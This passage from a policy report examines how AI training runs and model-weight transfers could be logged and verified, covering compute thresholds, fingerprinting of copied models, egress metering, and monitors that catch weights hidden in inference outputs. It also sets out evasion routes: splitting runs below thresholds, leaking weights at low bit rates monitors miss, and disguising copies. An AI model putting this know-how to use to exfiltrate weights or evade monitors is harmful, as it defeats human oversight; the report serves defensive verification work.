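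Training should far exceed these limits. A run on a trillion tokens uses a million times as much input as a million-token request. Splitting the run into small steps doesn't get around the limit, because each step starts from weights that the previous step has changed. For a large current model, the weights and optimizer state come to 10 to 20 terabytes, at least 5 million times the size of the permitted input.

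It isn't yet clear whether the limits exclude every kind of training. An operator might find ways to shrink the state carried from step to step, though the reduction would have to be enormous. The limits also have to be higher for customers who send video or very long documents, which narrows the margin. Exact reproduction may slow down inference, as it does training.

### Chips on nobody's list

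These methods can't prevent training on unlisted chips, however good they become. The AI Futures Project estimates what share of the world's AI computing power might escape monitoring under its plan, and the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval is 0.1%. At that share, a sensible target for checks on known chips is to slow hidden training there by a factor of 1,000. The unlisted chips could then do as much hidden training as all the known ones, so stricter checks would add little.

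Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each as fast as those in the example cluster. The table shows how long the unlisted chips would need, all working together, if they made up different shares of that total. Only the 0.1% share comes from the AI Futures Project. The larger shares show what happens if that figure is too optimistic.

| Unlisted share | Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for the example run |
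|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 1,000 days |
| 1% | 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 100 days |
| 5% | 500,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 20 days |

Even at 0.1%, or 10,000 chips, a secret project could pass the EU threshold in less than two weeks. But a 2% error in accounting for the listed chips would hide 20 times as much computing power. If the optimistic estimate is right, known data centers are the larger problem for now.

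Finding the unlisted chips would depend on outside evidence such as satellite images, sales records and informants. Distributed training, in which several smaller sites work on one model, could make each site harder to notice. Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that this worry was overstated in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by Transformer in early 2025. They wrote that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train a leading model, even across several sites, and that anyone else would need a great deal of money, scarce chips, and large fiber-optic projects to connect the buildings.

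The argument is more convincing for companies than for states, which can pay for secrecy and restrict access to a site. It is also somewhat out of date. The article's example of a model trained with DiLoCo, which lets separate sites exchange updates less often, had 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B has seven times as many. The article also warned that reinforcement learning might be easier to distribute because it needs fewer exchanges between chips, although Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI stressed that this was uncertain.

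Distributed training can also make a large run appear to fall below a FLOP threshold, even when nobody is hiding any chips. Suppose Company A splits the example run equally among ten sites and logs each part separately. Each entry then shows 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold of 10^26, although the whole run is far above it. A site with 10,000 of the example chips would also have been below the cluster reporting threshold in the revoked American order. The log therefore needs a field that links all the parts of a run, and the verifier needs a way to find parts that an operator has failed to link.

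Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold, because developers can train an equally capable model with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 after about three years and four months. The 10,000 unlisted chips could then train it in 12 days instead of 116.

In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic expected researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make rules for giant clusters much less useful. Another participant replied that the plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress. A third estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, small hidden clusters would benefit less than the critic feared.

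A regulator could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but the checks would have to become more precise at the same rate. Compute accounting would need an error below 0.12% to rule out an unrecorded run of 10^24 FLOP on the example cluster.

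## Can a transfer of model weights be seen and recorded?

A hidden training run keeps thousands of chips busy for days or weeks, which gives a verifier time to notice it, but copying the finished model can take 80 seconds and leaves the original in place. A verifier can record transfers fairly reliably if the sender or the receiver wants them recorded. If both want to hide a transfer, the verifier has to measure the data leaving the building or wait for a copy to turn up.

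For logging purposes, a transfer is any copying of weights to another site or into another organization's control. Company A might send the example model to its own second data center, to a cloud company that sells access to it, to a customer that wants to run it on its own machines, or to a government agency for testing. An employee might also carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. Loading the model onto another rack in the same building wouldn't count, because a busy site does this constantly and the log would have too many entries to be useful. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would count, but the log would be of little use for that model afterwards because nobody could list everyone who received it.

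### Why weights are harder to track than uranium

Uranium can't be in two places at once, which helps nuclear inspectors keep track of it. If a store holds 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30, it should then hold 90. If inspectors find only 85, they know that 5 kilograms are missing, even if nobody saw them leave.

Sending weights, by contrast, leaves the original in place. After Company A sends the example model to Company B, an inspection of Company A's disks would find the same terabyte as before. Company B can make ten more copies in an afternoon, and it can also send the file back and keep a copy. The memory-wipe test described earlier might show that particular machines had kept nothing, but it couldn't rule out a copy on a drive in a safe.

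The verifier therefore can't work out what has gone from what is left. It needs evidence of the transfer itself.

### Two records of one transfer

One source of evidence is the receiver. In a two-sided record, the sender and the receiver log the same transfer separately, and the verifier matches their entries. Nobody appears to have published a design of this kind for model weights, but a simple version would need only four steps:

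1. Before sending the file, Company A logs the transfer.
2. Company B computes the hash of the file that arrives and logs its own entry within, say, a day. It can't see Company A's entry, so it can't simply copy it.
3. The verifier compares the two entries.
4. If an entry has no match, the verifier asks both companies why.

| Company A's log | Company B's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
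| Entry | Matching entry | The transfer took place as described, or the companies agreed on a false account |
| Entry | No entry | The file never arrived, Company B didn't log it, or Company A named the wrong receiver |
| No entry | Entry | Company A didn't log it, or somebody else sent the copy |
| Entry | Entry with a different hash | The file was damaged, one company logged the wrong version, or one entry is false |
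| No entry | No entry | There was no transfer, or both companies hid it |

A two-sided record is good for catching carelessness and lies by one side. If honest mistakes were the only problem, the verifier could also estimate how many transfers both sides had missed, using the capture-recapture method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose senders log 950 transfers in a year, receivers log 940, and 893 appear in both sets of logs. Receivers have then logged 94% of the transfers that senders logged. If they also logged 94% of the transfers that senders missed, the true total is 940 / 0.94, or 1,000. Together, the logs list 997 different transfers, so about three are missing from both.

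This estimate assumes that senders and receivers make their mistakes independently. Two companies that agree to hide a transfer will both leave it out, and the figures won't change. Theft has the same effect, because a thief doesn't log a receipt and the victim may not know there is anything to report. A receiver in a country outside the regime may keep no log. A two-sided record is therefore least likely to contain the transfers that would worry a government most.

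### Recognizing an altered copy

Matching hashes works only if the file stays the same. Companies often compress a model before using it by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the example model shrinks to 250 gigabytes. It behaves much as before, but its hash no longer matches. Fine-tuning also changes the hash.

An operator can record declared alterations in the log. Company A adds an entry for the compressed model and lists the old hash as its starting weights. Since compression is a short computation, the verifier could repeat it and check that the result has the recorded hash. To identify an undeclared copy, investigators need a test of similarity.

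*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares weights directly. It reads the weights at the same scattered positions in two models and measures how closely the two sets align, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read only 149 megabytes of the copy's 4.4 gigabytes.

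The tool combined this score with three other measurements. In a test, it found the right parent for all 13 altered models and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but the test was small. A tool that missed a fifth of altered models would still find the right parent for all 13 about 5% of the time, and a tool that falsely matched 2.7% of unrelated pairs would make no false matches among 107 about as often.

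The score excluded two harder cases. The tool found no match for a model that its developer had expanded from 32 layers to 48. Its result was inconclusive for a copy in a compressed format it couldn't fully read, although it ranked the true parent first. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that deliberate disguise can defeat most of their measurements. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) adds that extensive fine-tuning clearly lowers some scores based on weights.

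A similarity score means little unless people know how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a model from Huawei and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until somebody showed that unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. A verifier that already held confidential reference data for each logged model could have rerun it.

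Some tests also detect similarities unrelated to copying. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports an average score of 0.22 for unrelated models and 0.39 for fine-tuned models compared with their originals, but the highest average was for another group of models, which shared no weights.

If a suspect model is available only through an online service, investigators have to compare its behavior rather than its weights. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran an existing test that uses only a model's outputs. It identified 146 of 160 derived models and made one false match in 2,400 unrelated pairs. That error rate is low enough for checking a single suspect but not for a wide search. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories, so comparing one stolen model with all of them would produce about 1,200 false matches at the same rate.

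*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test better suited to screening millions of models because it gives an exact probability that an unrelated model would match by chance. An investigator screening that many can require a much smaller probability before treating a model as a match. The test compares the suspect model with the developer's record of the original model's training, so a log that fixes the order of the training data could also help identify stolen copies.

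Behavior tests have their own weaknesses. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text answers from the suspect model, but it assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade the test. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) finds that ordinary differences in how companies run a model can defeat some behavioral fingerprints, even when nobody is trying to evade them.

Most of these tests can show that two models are related but not which came first, which matters if Company A and Company B each claim to have developed the original. Li and colleagues work out the order by adding a third related model. The three models form a triangle, with the original at one corner and two fine-tuned versions at the others. Fine-tuning for different purposes usually moves the weights in unrelated directions, so the angle at the original is close to 90 degrees. If both versions moved equally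 far, the angles at their corners are about 45 degrees. The model with the widest angle is therefore probably the original.

This method chose correctly in 95.3% of decisions across 176 models. But Li and colleagues checked its choices against the family histories that developers had declared on Hugging Face, which nobody verifies. The method also requires the weights of all three models. Even a correct answer would establish only the family relationship, not the date or route of the transfer.

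### Measuring what leaves the building

Egress is the data that leaves a data center. A meter on the outgoing cables measures the amount of egress without reading its contents, and a one-terabyte model is hard to send unnoticed. At 10 gigabits per second, its 8 × 10^12 bits take 800 seconds to send. The table assumes that the transfer uses the whole connection.

| Speed of connection | Example model (1 terabyte) | Compressed copy (250 gigabytes) |
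|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | About 63 years |

The verifier compares the meter's total with the logged transfers and the other traffic that the operator has declared. If a site normally sends its customers 2 terabytes of text a day, an undeclared 1-terabyte copy of the weights raises the total by half and is easy to see. If the site sends 200 terabytes a day because its customers generate video, the same copy adds 0.5% and could be mistaken for normal variation. An attacker could also spread the copy over 100 days, adding only 10 gigabytes a day. A meter on a cable can't detect weights carried out on a drive, so the site would still need guards and searches.

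The network taps in Cankaya's draft hash traffic as well as count it. The operator and the verifier each store the hashes, which creates two records of the traffic without any help from the receiver, so the method could still work if both companies stayed silent. However, the taps hash arbitrary slices of traffic, so the model's own hash, 7b2e…90d4, wouldn't appear among the stored hashes. To find the file, the verifier would need the operator's list of what the traffic contained.

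Cankaya aims for all or almost all outgoing traffic to be explainable, meaning that a check could recompute it from the servers' known activity. An unexplained terabyte would then stand out even at the site that serves video. The draft leaves open how practical this is, because remote logins, file loading and management software all produce traffic unrelated to answering customers.

### A public log with a speed limit

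The AI Futures Project proposes a more drastic approach for the US–China agreement in its scenario. Companies would train models in research data centers and serve customers from separate inference data centers. The weights, some of the training data and a few other secrets would stay in an internal database that no human could view directly. A public database would record everything that entered or left a research data center, including what researchers asked its machines to do. Data could leave at no more than about 1 megabyte per second. People would bid for a share of this capacity in a continuous auction, and anyone could read what they sent.

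An attacker who took over the entire connection would need 11.6 days to copy the example model, or 2.9 days for the compressed version, and the public could inspect the traffic throughout. With 1% of the connection, copying the uncompressed model would take more than three years. But if the traffic is public and someone managed to hide weights in it, an accomplice could download them along with everyone else, and the log wouldn't show who had received the model.

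The limit also needs a large exception, because finished models have to move from the research data centers to the inference data centers. The files are so big that the plan provides a fast connection for them. That connection would be the obvious place for a two-sided record.

The plan also does not try to keep algorithms secret in the way it protects weights. An algorithm may be short enough to memorize, and the project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. The project accepts this leakage in return for public scrutiny of the research.

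### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An inference data center can't close its outgoing connection because it has to send answers to customers. An attacker who controlled its servers might hide pieces of the model in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by replaying the inference.

The company logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices as it writes. A separate, trusted server then takes a random sample of answers, repeats the choices from the same seeds and compares the results token by token. Because the server already has the finished text, it can check all the tokens at once. For short exchanges, this uses chips roughly three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer does.

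Honest repeats sometimes differ because of rounding, as they do in training, so the trusted server scores how plausible each token would be if an honest server had produced it and accepts those above a threshold. An attacker can still leak information by choosing among the acceptable tokens. The attacker can convey nothing at a point in the answer where the server would accept only one token, and at most one bit where it would accept two. Adding these amounts across the answer gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever method the attacker uses.

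They tested the system on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. If a company sent out a terabyte of answers a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, the developer might well have replaced the model.

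The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 10^-2, or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10^-2 percent, or 0.01%, a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token, as the scoring method suggests, over 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at the 1% rate, compared with about 5% at the 0.01% rate.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tackle this problem by combining evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by some factor after each answer. Suppose that at most 20% of honest answers contain a mismatch that looks suspicious. The monitor might triple the score after an answer with such a mismatch and halve it after an answer without one. On honest traffic, the average factor is then at most:

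0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1

Without an attack, the score therefore doesn't grow on average. Because it also starts at 1 and stays positive, it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. During an attack, suspicious mismatches become more common and the score climbs. Five in a row would raise it from 1 to 243.

The real monitor averages seven scores of this kind and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, including 0.5% for the risk that the researchers underestimated the honest mismatch rate. A company that monitored 10,000 servers separately should expect false alarms on no more than about 100 of them, however long the monitors ran. The guarantee holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts stay as they were when the researchers measured honest traffic. After a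 software update, the company may have to measure honest traffic again.

The researchers tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 resampled streams of 250 answers for each setting. The monitor raised no false alarms. When the attacker didn't know the seed, it detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. The table shows the share of those attacks that the monitor detected within 250 answers, at three leakage rates, measured in bits per token.

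| Model | Slowest leak | Medium leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B produce more mismatches even without an attack, which makes an attack harder to distinguish. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show whether these two models' architecture is the cause.

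At 0.030 bits per token, the example model would take about 2.6 × 10^14 tokens to leak. A company that produced a trillion tokens a day would lose it in almost nine months, or the compressed version in a little over two. Small secrets could leak much sooner. The 250 answers in a test stream contain about 70,000 tokens, which at 0.030 bits each could leak about 266 bytes, enough for eight typical encryption keys. Longer monitoring might expose some of the slower attacks, but not one whose mismatches stayed within the honest range.

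The earlier system, from Rinberg and colleagues, did worse in a comparison by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. They set an alarm to go off at the first token that the earlier system's rule classed as dangerous, and it went off in at least 98% of honest streams and in none of the attacks without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had let each company decide when scores should trigger an alarm, so a better rule might get better results from the same scores. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers.

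Both systems are meant to protect an honest company from an intruder. They assume a complete log of outgoing answers, a trusted server to check them and no other way for the weights to leave the building. If Company A itself wanted to smuggle out the weights, it would control the log and could tamper with the baseline measurements of legitimate traffic. A verifier that distrusted the company would have to collect the answers with its own network taps and measure the baseline when it had good reason to believe the traffic was legitimate.

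## Which independent sources can confirm or contradict the record?

Meters and network taps inside a data center need the operator's cooperation, and a dishonest operator might tamper with them. A verifier can also look for corroboration, which is evidence about a log entry from a source the operator does not control. These sources include the companies that sell the operator chips and electricity, the firms that photograph its buildings from space, and its own staff. They provide plenty of evidence about a large training run but very little about a transfer of weights.

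### Six layers and ten methods

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One is security features built into AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, with network taps as one layer and sensors that measure quantities such as power as the other. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

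Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods and group them by whose permission they need:

- **No permission:** remote sensing (such as satellite images), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Permission from the country concerned:** inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers.
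- **Agreement on chip design:** tracking the location of chips, and chips that automatically report unauthorized use.

The two lists overlap, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and suppliers' documents only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. They add that evading them might expose the state in other ways. For example, a government that hid a data center under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and each extra contractor could inform on the government.

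A record-only body can't demand entry to a building, so the methods that need no permission matter most to it.

### Chips and money

A verifier can check the list of chips in a log against sales and customs records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia cataloged the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. If the other 50,000 were as fast as the chips in the example cluster, they could complete the example run in 200 days. The mismatch doesn't show where those chips are, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them to China.

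Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the total.

Tracing individual shipments seems to catch only a small part of chip diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. In one case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, American prosecutors allege the diversion of $2.5 billion in chips, almost 190 times as much.

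If an operator rents its chips, the cloud company's bills should match the dates and chip-hours in the log. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run would cost $480 million, which would be hard to omit from a company's accounts by accident. But regulators rarely see these bills. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies don't publish how much computing Chinese customers rent or, as far as its author knows, report it to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for "Know Your Customer" rules, like those that make banks identify their clients.

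### Electricity and images

A large cluster is difficult to hide because it needs so much power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find AI data centers by looking for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use, and from that, the number of chips.

The example cluster shows what these methods could reveal. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, the cluster would draw 174 megawatts, including Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment in and around the servers. Cooling and other losses could raise the site's peak demand to 209 megawatts. Such a site would cost about $6.6 billion by Epoch AI's rule of thumb for construction and equipment.

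Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. An estimate of 174 megawatts therefore suggests a true value between 124 and 244 megawatts, which corresponds to about 71,000 to 140,000 chips if the chip type is known. That would contradict a log listing 10,000 chips, but not one listing 90,000.

Larger errors are possible. Epoch AI's researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers also often can't tell which company is using a site, because rental agreements are secret.

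As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is missing because the researchers give priority to large sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. A government with its own satellites could probably find many more sites, though small data centers in ordinary buildings would remain hard to spot.

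Satellite images have already contradicted operators' public claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. On 21 April 2025, the developer said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still seemed incomplete in August. The developer may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the images gave outsiders evidence to question the claim.

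At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Electricity bills would have understated the site's power use, because they would have covered the 150 megawatts supplied by the local utility but not the power from the turbines.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction than for following what a finished site does, though they can sometimes show that a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI judged that one of the site's buildings was operating in an August 2026 image, based partly on colored traces left by moving cooling fans. Infrared images, which show heat, could add evidence. But the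 fans look the same whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers, and even a precise electricity bill sets only a loose limit on the number of operations the chips performed.

### Network carriers

A network carrier, the company that moves data between sites, can check the time and size of a weight transfer. It can usually also identify the network at the other end, but it can't tell what the data contains if the sender encrypts it.

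Carriers commonly measure a customer's traffic as an average over five minutes. Transferring the example model at 100 gigabits per second would add about 27 gigabits per second to one of those averages. This increase would be obvious at a quiet site but easy to overlook at a busy one. The monthly bill might not change, so a verifier would need the measurements behind it, which carriers may not keep for long. If Company A owns the cable between its two data centers, no outside carrier will have measured the traffic.

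Nobody appears to have tested how reliably carriers' records reveal transfers of model weights.

### Inspectors, staff and spies

Inspectors can check the site and the list of chips more precisely than any satellite can. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 report suggests inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with existing technology. They could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of every chip, as a verifier replays only a sample of segments.

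Baker and colleagues suggest adopting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms. However, an inspector who counts chips can't tell what they were used for earlier. Wasil and colleagues say that to detect a past training run, inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity.

Staff can provide information about the past. Interviewers could ask the head of training about the code, data and dates in an entry, then ask engineers the same questions separately. People who have agreed on a false story may struggle to keep it consistent. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

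Whistleblowers might expose almost any false or missing entry in the log, but only if they know the log is wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees read some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person. An engineer who had worked on an unlogged run would then notice the omission, and the regular meetings would give the employer less opportunity to block a report.

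Financial rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues describe the American securities-fraud program, which pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting sanctions. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' funds received $83 million from a $415 million settlement. A record-only regime has no sanctions from which to pay such rewards. Even if it could draw on California's maximum penalty of $1 million, 30% would be only $300,000, which is little compensation for a well-paid researcher who might never work in the industry again.

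National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the operator's consent or knowledge. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. An independent verifier would similarly depend on states that might withhold evidence to protect their sources, or exaggerate it to embarrass a rival.

The table compares the main sources. Most of the delays are rough estimates, because no one has run these checks against an AI log.

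| Source | Log fields it can check | Known accuracy | Likely delay | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | Operator, chips | Epoch AI assumes that 10–80% of diverted chips come to light | About three months from sale to use; longer for investigations | Buyers, resellers or the seller |
| Cloud bills | Operator, chips, dates, chip-hours | Potentially exact for rented chips; no published test | About a month | Cloud company and customer together |
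| Electricity supply | Site, dates, rough limit on total computation | Good for energy delivered; poor for FLOP; misses on-site generators | Minutes for a live meter; a month for a bill | Utility, or an operator with access to the meter |
| Satellite and thermal images | Site, approximate number of chips | Power within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of Epoch AI's estimates | Days to weeks | Operator, by concealing equipment |
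| Network carriers | Sender, receiver's network, time and size of transfer | Untested for weights | Minutes to a month | Carrier |
| Inspectors | Site, chips | Potentially exact for a count; poor for past activity | Until the next visit | Operator, by preparing the site, or a corrupt inspector |
| Staff interviews | Person responsible, dates, code and data, authorization | Unknown | Until the next interview | Staff who agree on a story |
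| Whistleblowers | Any field known to them | Unknown | Days to years, or never | A mistaken or malicious informant |
| National intelligence | Any field | Unknown to the public | Unpredictable | The agency's own government, or the target through deception |

### Why a transfer leaves so little evidence

A verifier could check the example run against most of these sources. The operator would need to buy or rent 100,000 chips, power and cool them for 100 days, and employ a large team. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain data centers.

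The more people know about a breach, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 287 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^287, or 94%. If only two engineers know about a secret weight transfer, the chance is 2%.

The figure for the training run is probably too high, because most contributors wouldn't know what the company had logged, and a company could restrict that knowledge to a few carefully chosen people. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over some of the work, which would leave fewer people to come forward.

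Transferring model weights requires no new chips or buildings and hardly any extra power, so satellites and electricity meters can't help detect it. Chip sales can show only that the receiver has machines capable of running the model. If the sender uses a public network, the carrier may have a record of a brief rise in traffic. If someone carries the weights on a drive, there may be no record outside the two parties.

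Journalists may reveal transfers that carriers' records don't cover. According to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data for training AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers, and that they planned to take the finished models back to China. In June, Malaysia's government was still trying to verify the reports. Carriers would have had no record of the data because it traveled in luggage, and the public learned of the plan about three months after the flight.

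### When three sources count as one

Several sources that agree make a stronger case than one, provided they don't share the same mistake. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that Company A has left a large run out of its log. The verifier then finds three pieces of evidence for a missing run, each five times as likely to appear if the run exists as if it doesn't.

If the three are independent, the verifier multiplies the odds by 5 three times:

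1/19 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/19

Odds of 125 to 19 correspond to a probability of 125/144, or 87%. But if the evidence consists of an electricity bill, a regional power statistic and a company energy report, all based on the same meter at Company A's site, the verifier has only one piece of evidence and should multiply by 5 only once. The odds are then 5 to 19, which is a probability of 21%.

Even an occasional shared fault makes a large difference. Suppose that each source points to a missing run in 50% of cases where there is one and in 10% where there isn't. By chance alone, all three would wrongly accuse an honest operator only once in a thousand cases. Now add a fault that makes all three point to a missing run 2% of the time, whatever the operator has done:

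- With a missing run: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5^3 = 14.3%
- With an honest operator: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1^3 = 2.1%

The three results together are now only about 6.8 times as likely if a run is missing as if none is, instead of 125 times. They raise the probability of a missing run from 5% to 26%, not much more than a single source would. A verifier should therefore find out where each source gets its data before counting how many agree.

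It can be hard to tell whether estimates of a data center's power are independent. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others were models of the cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The agreement is encouraging, but Crusoe, the site's developer, had published figures for both the power and the number of chips. Two estimates based on these figures would agree even if Crusoe had exaggerated both.

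Epoch AI also estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers, and about 700,000 based on evidence of sales within China. The two kinds of evidence are different enough that their similar results make both estimates somewhat more credible. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the larger cases may also involve the same chips.

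The same caution applies when all three sources in the example find nothing. The probability of a missing run falls from 5% to 0.9% if their results are independent, but only to 2.8% if the results all come from a single meter.

### Checking a log without exposing secrets

More sources give a verifier a better chance of detecting a false entry, but also more chances to learn things unrelated to the log. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to know that its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war.

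An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A single cluster might serve customers, researchers, spies and the armed forces. An inspector who checked its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power and which sites support its military.

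Designers of verification systems argue that a verifier can check an entry without seeing all the information behind it. Harack and colleagues propose installing single-purpose hardware in data centers and building a separate data center that both sides have inspected, where computers could check secret files and release only the result. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Interviews can also be limited to subjects that both sides agree on in advance.

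The article in War on the Rocks calls the necessary property "filterability", meaning that the inspected side must be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on the verifier's promise to ignore the rest. Whether this is possible against a hostile state is still "conjecture", according to the article.

A rival can learn a good deal by combining even narrow answers. Suppose Company A's monitoring system sends the verifier one message a day, stating only whether the recorded work accounts for all the chips' time. A series of failed checks might reveal a technical problem, and a rival could compare the dates with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. Better AI tools would help the verifier find hidden runs, but they would also help it make these inferences, including from messages it had stored years earlier.

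Sending fewer messages would reveal less but delay any warning. With one message every 90 days, an unrecorded run on the example cluster could reach 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 90% of the full run, before the verifier received a warning. With daily messages, it would reach 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's reporting threshold.

This conflict is mild for some fields in the log. The location and approximate size of a large data center are already visible from space, so an operator reveals little by declaring them. The identity of the receiver in a weight transfer is much more sensitive, because outsiders probably can't discover it any other way. For the same reason, this field most needs an inspector or an informant to check it.

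Governments faced a similar choice in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both governments knew that inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. An agreement on AI might cover large training runs, which outsiders can partly see, and leave out transfers of weights.

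## What follows when record and evidence disagree and nobody can compel an answer?

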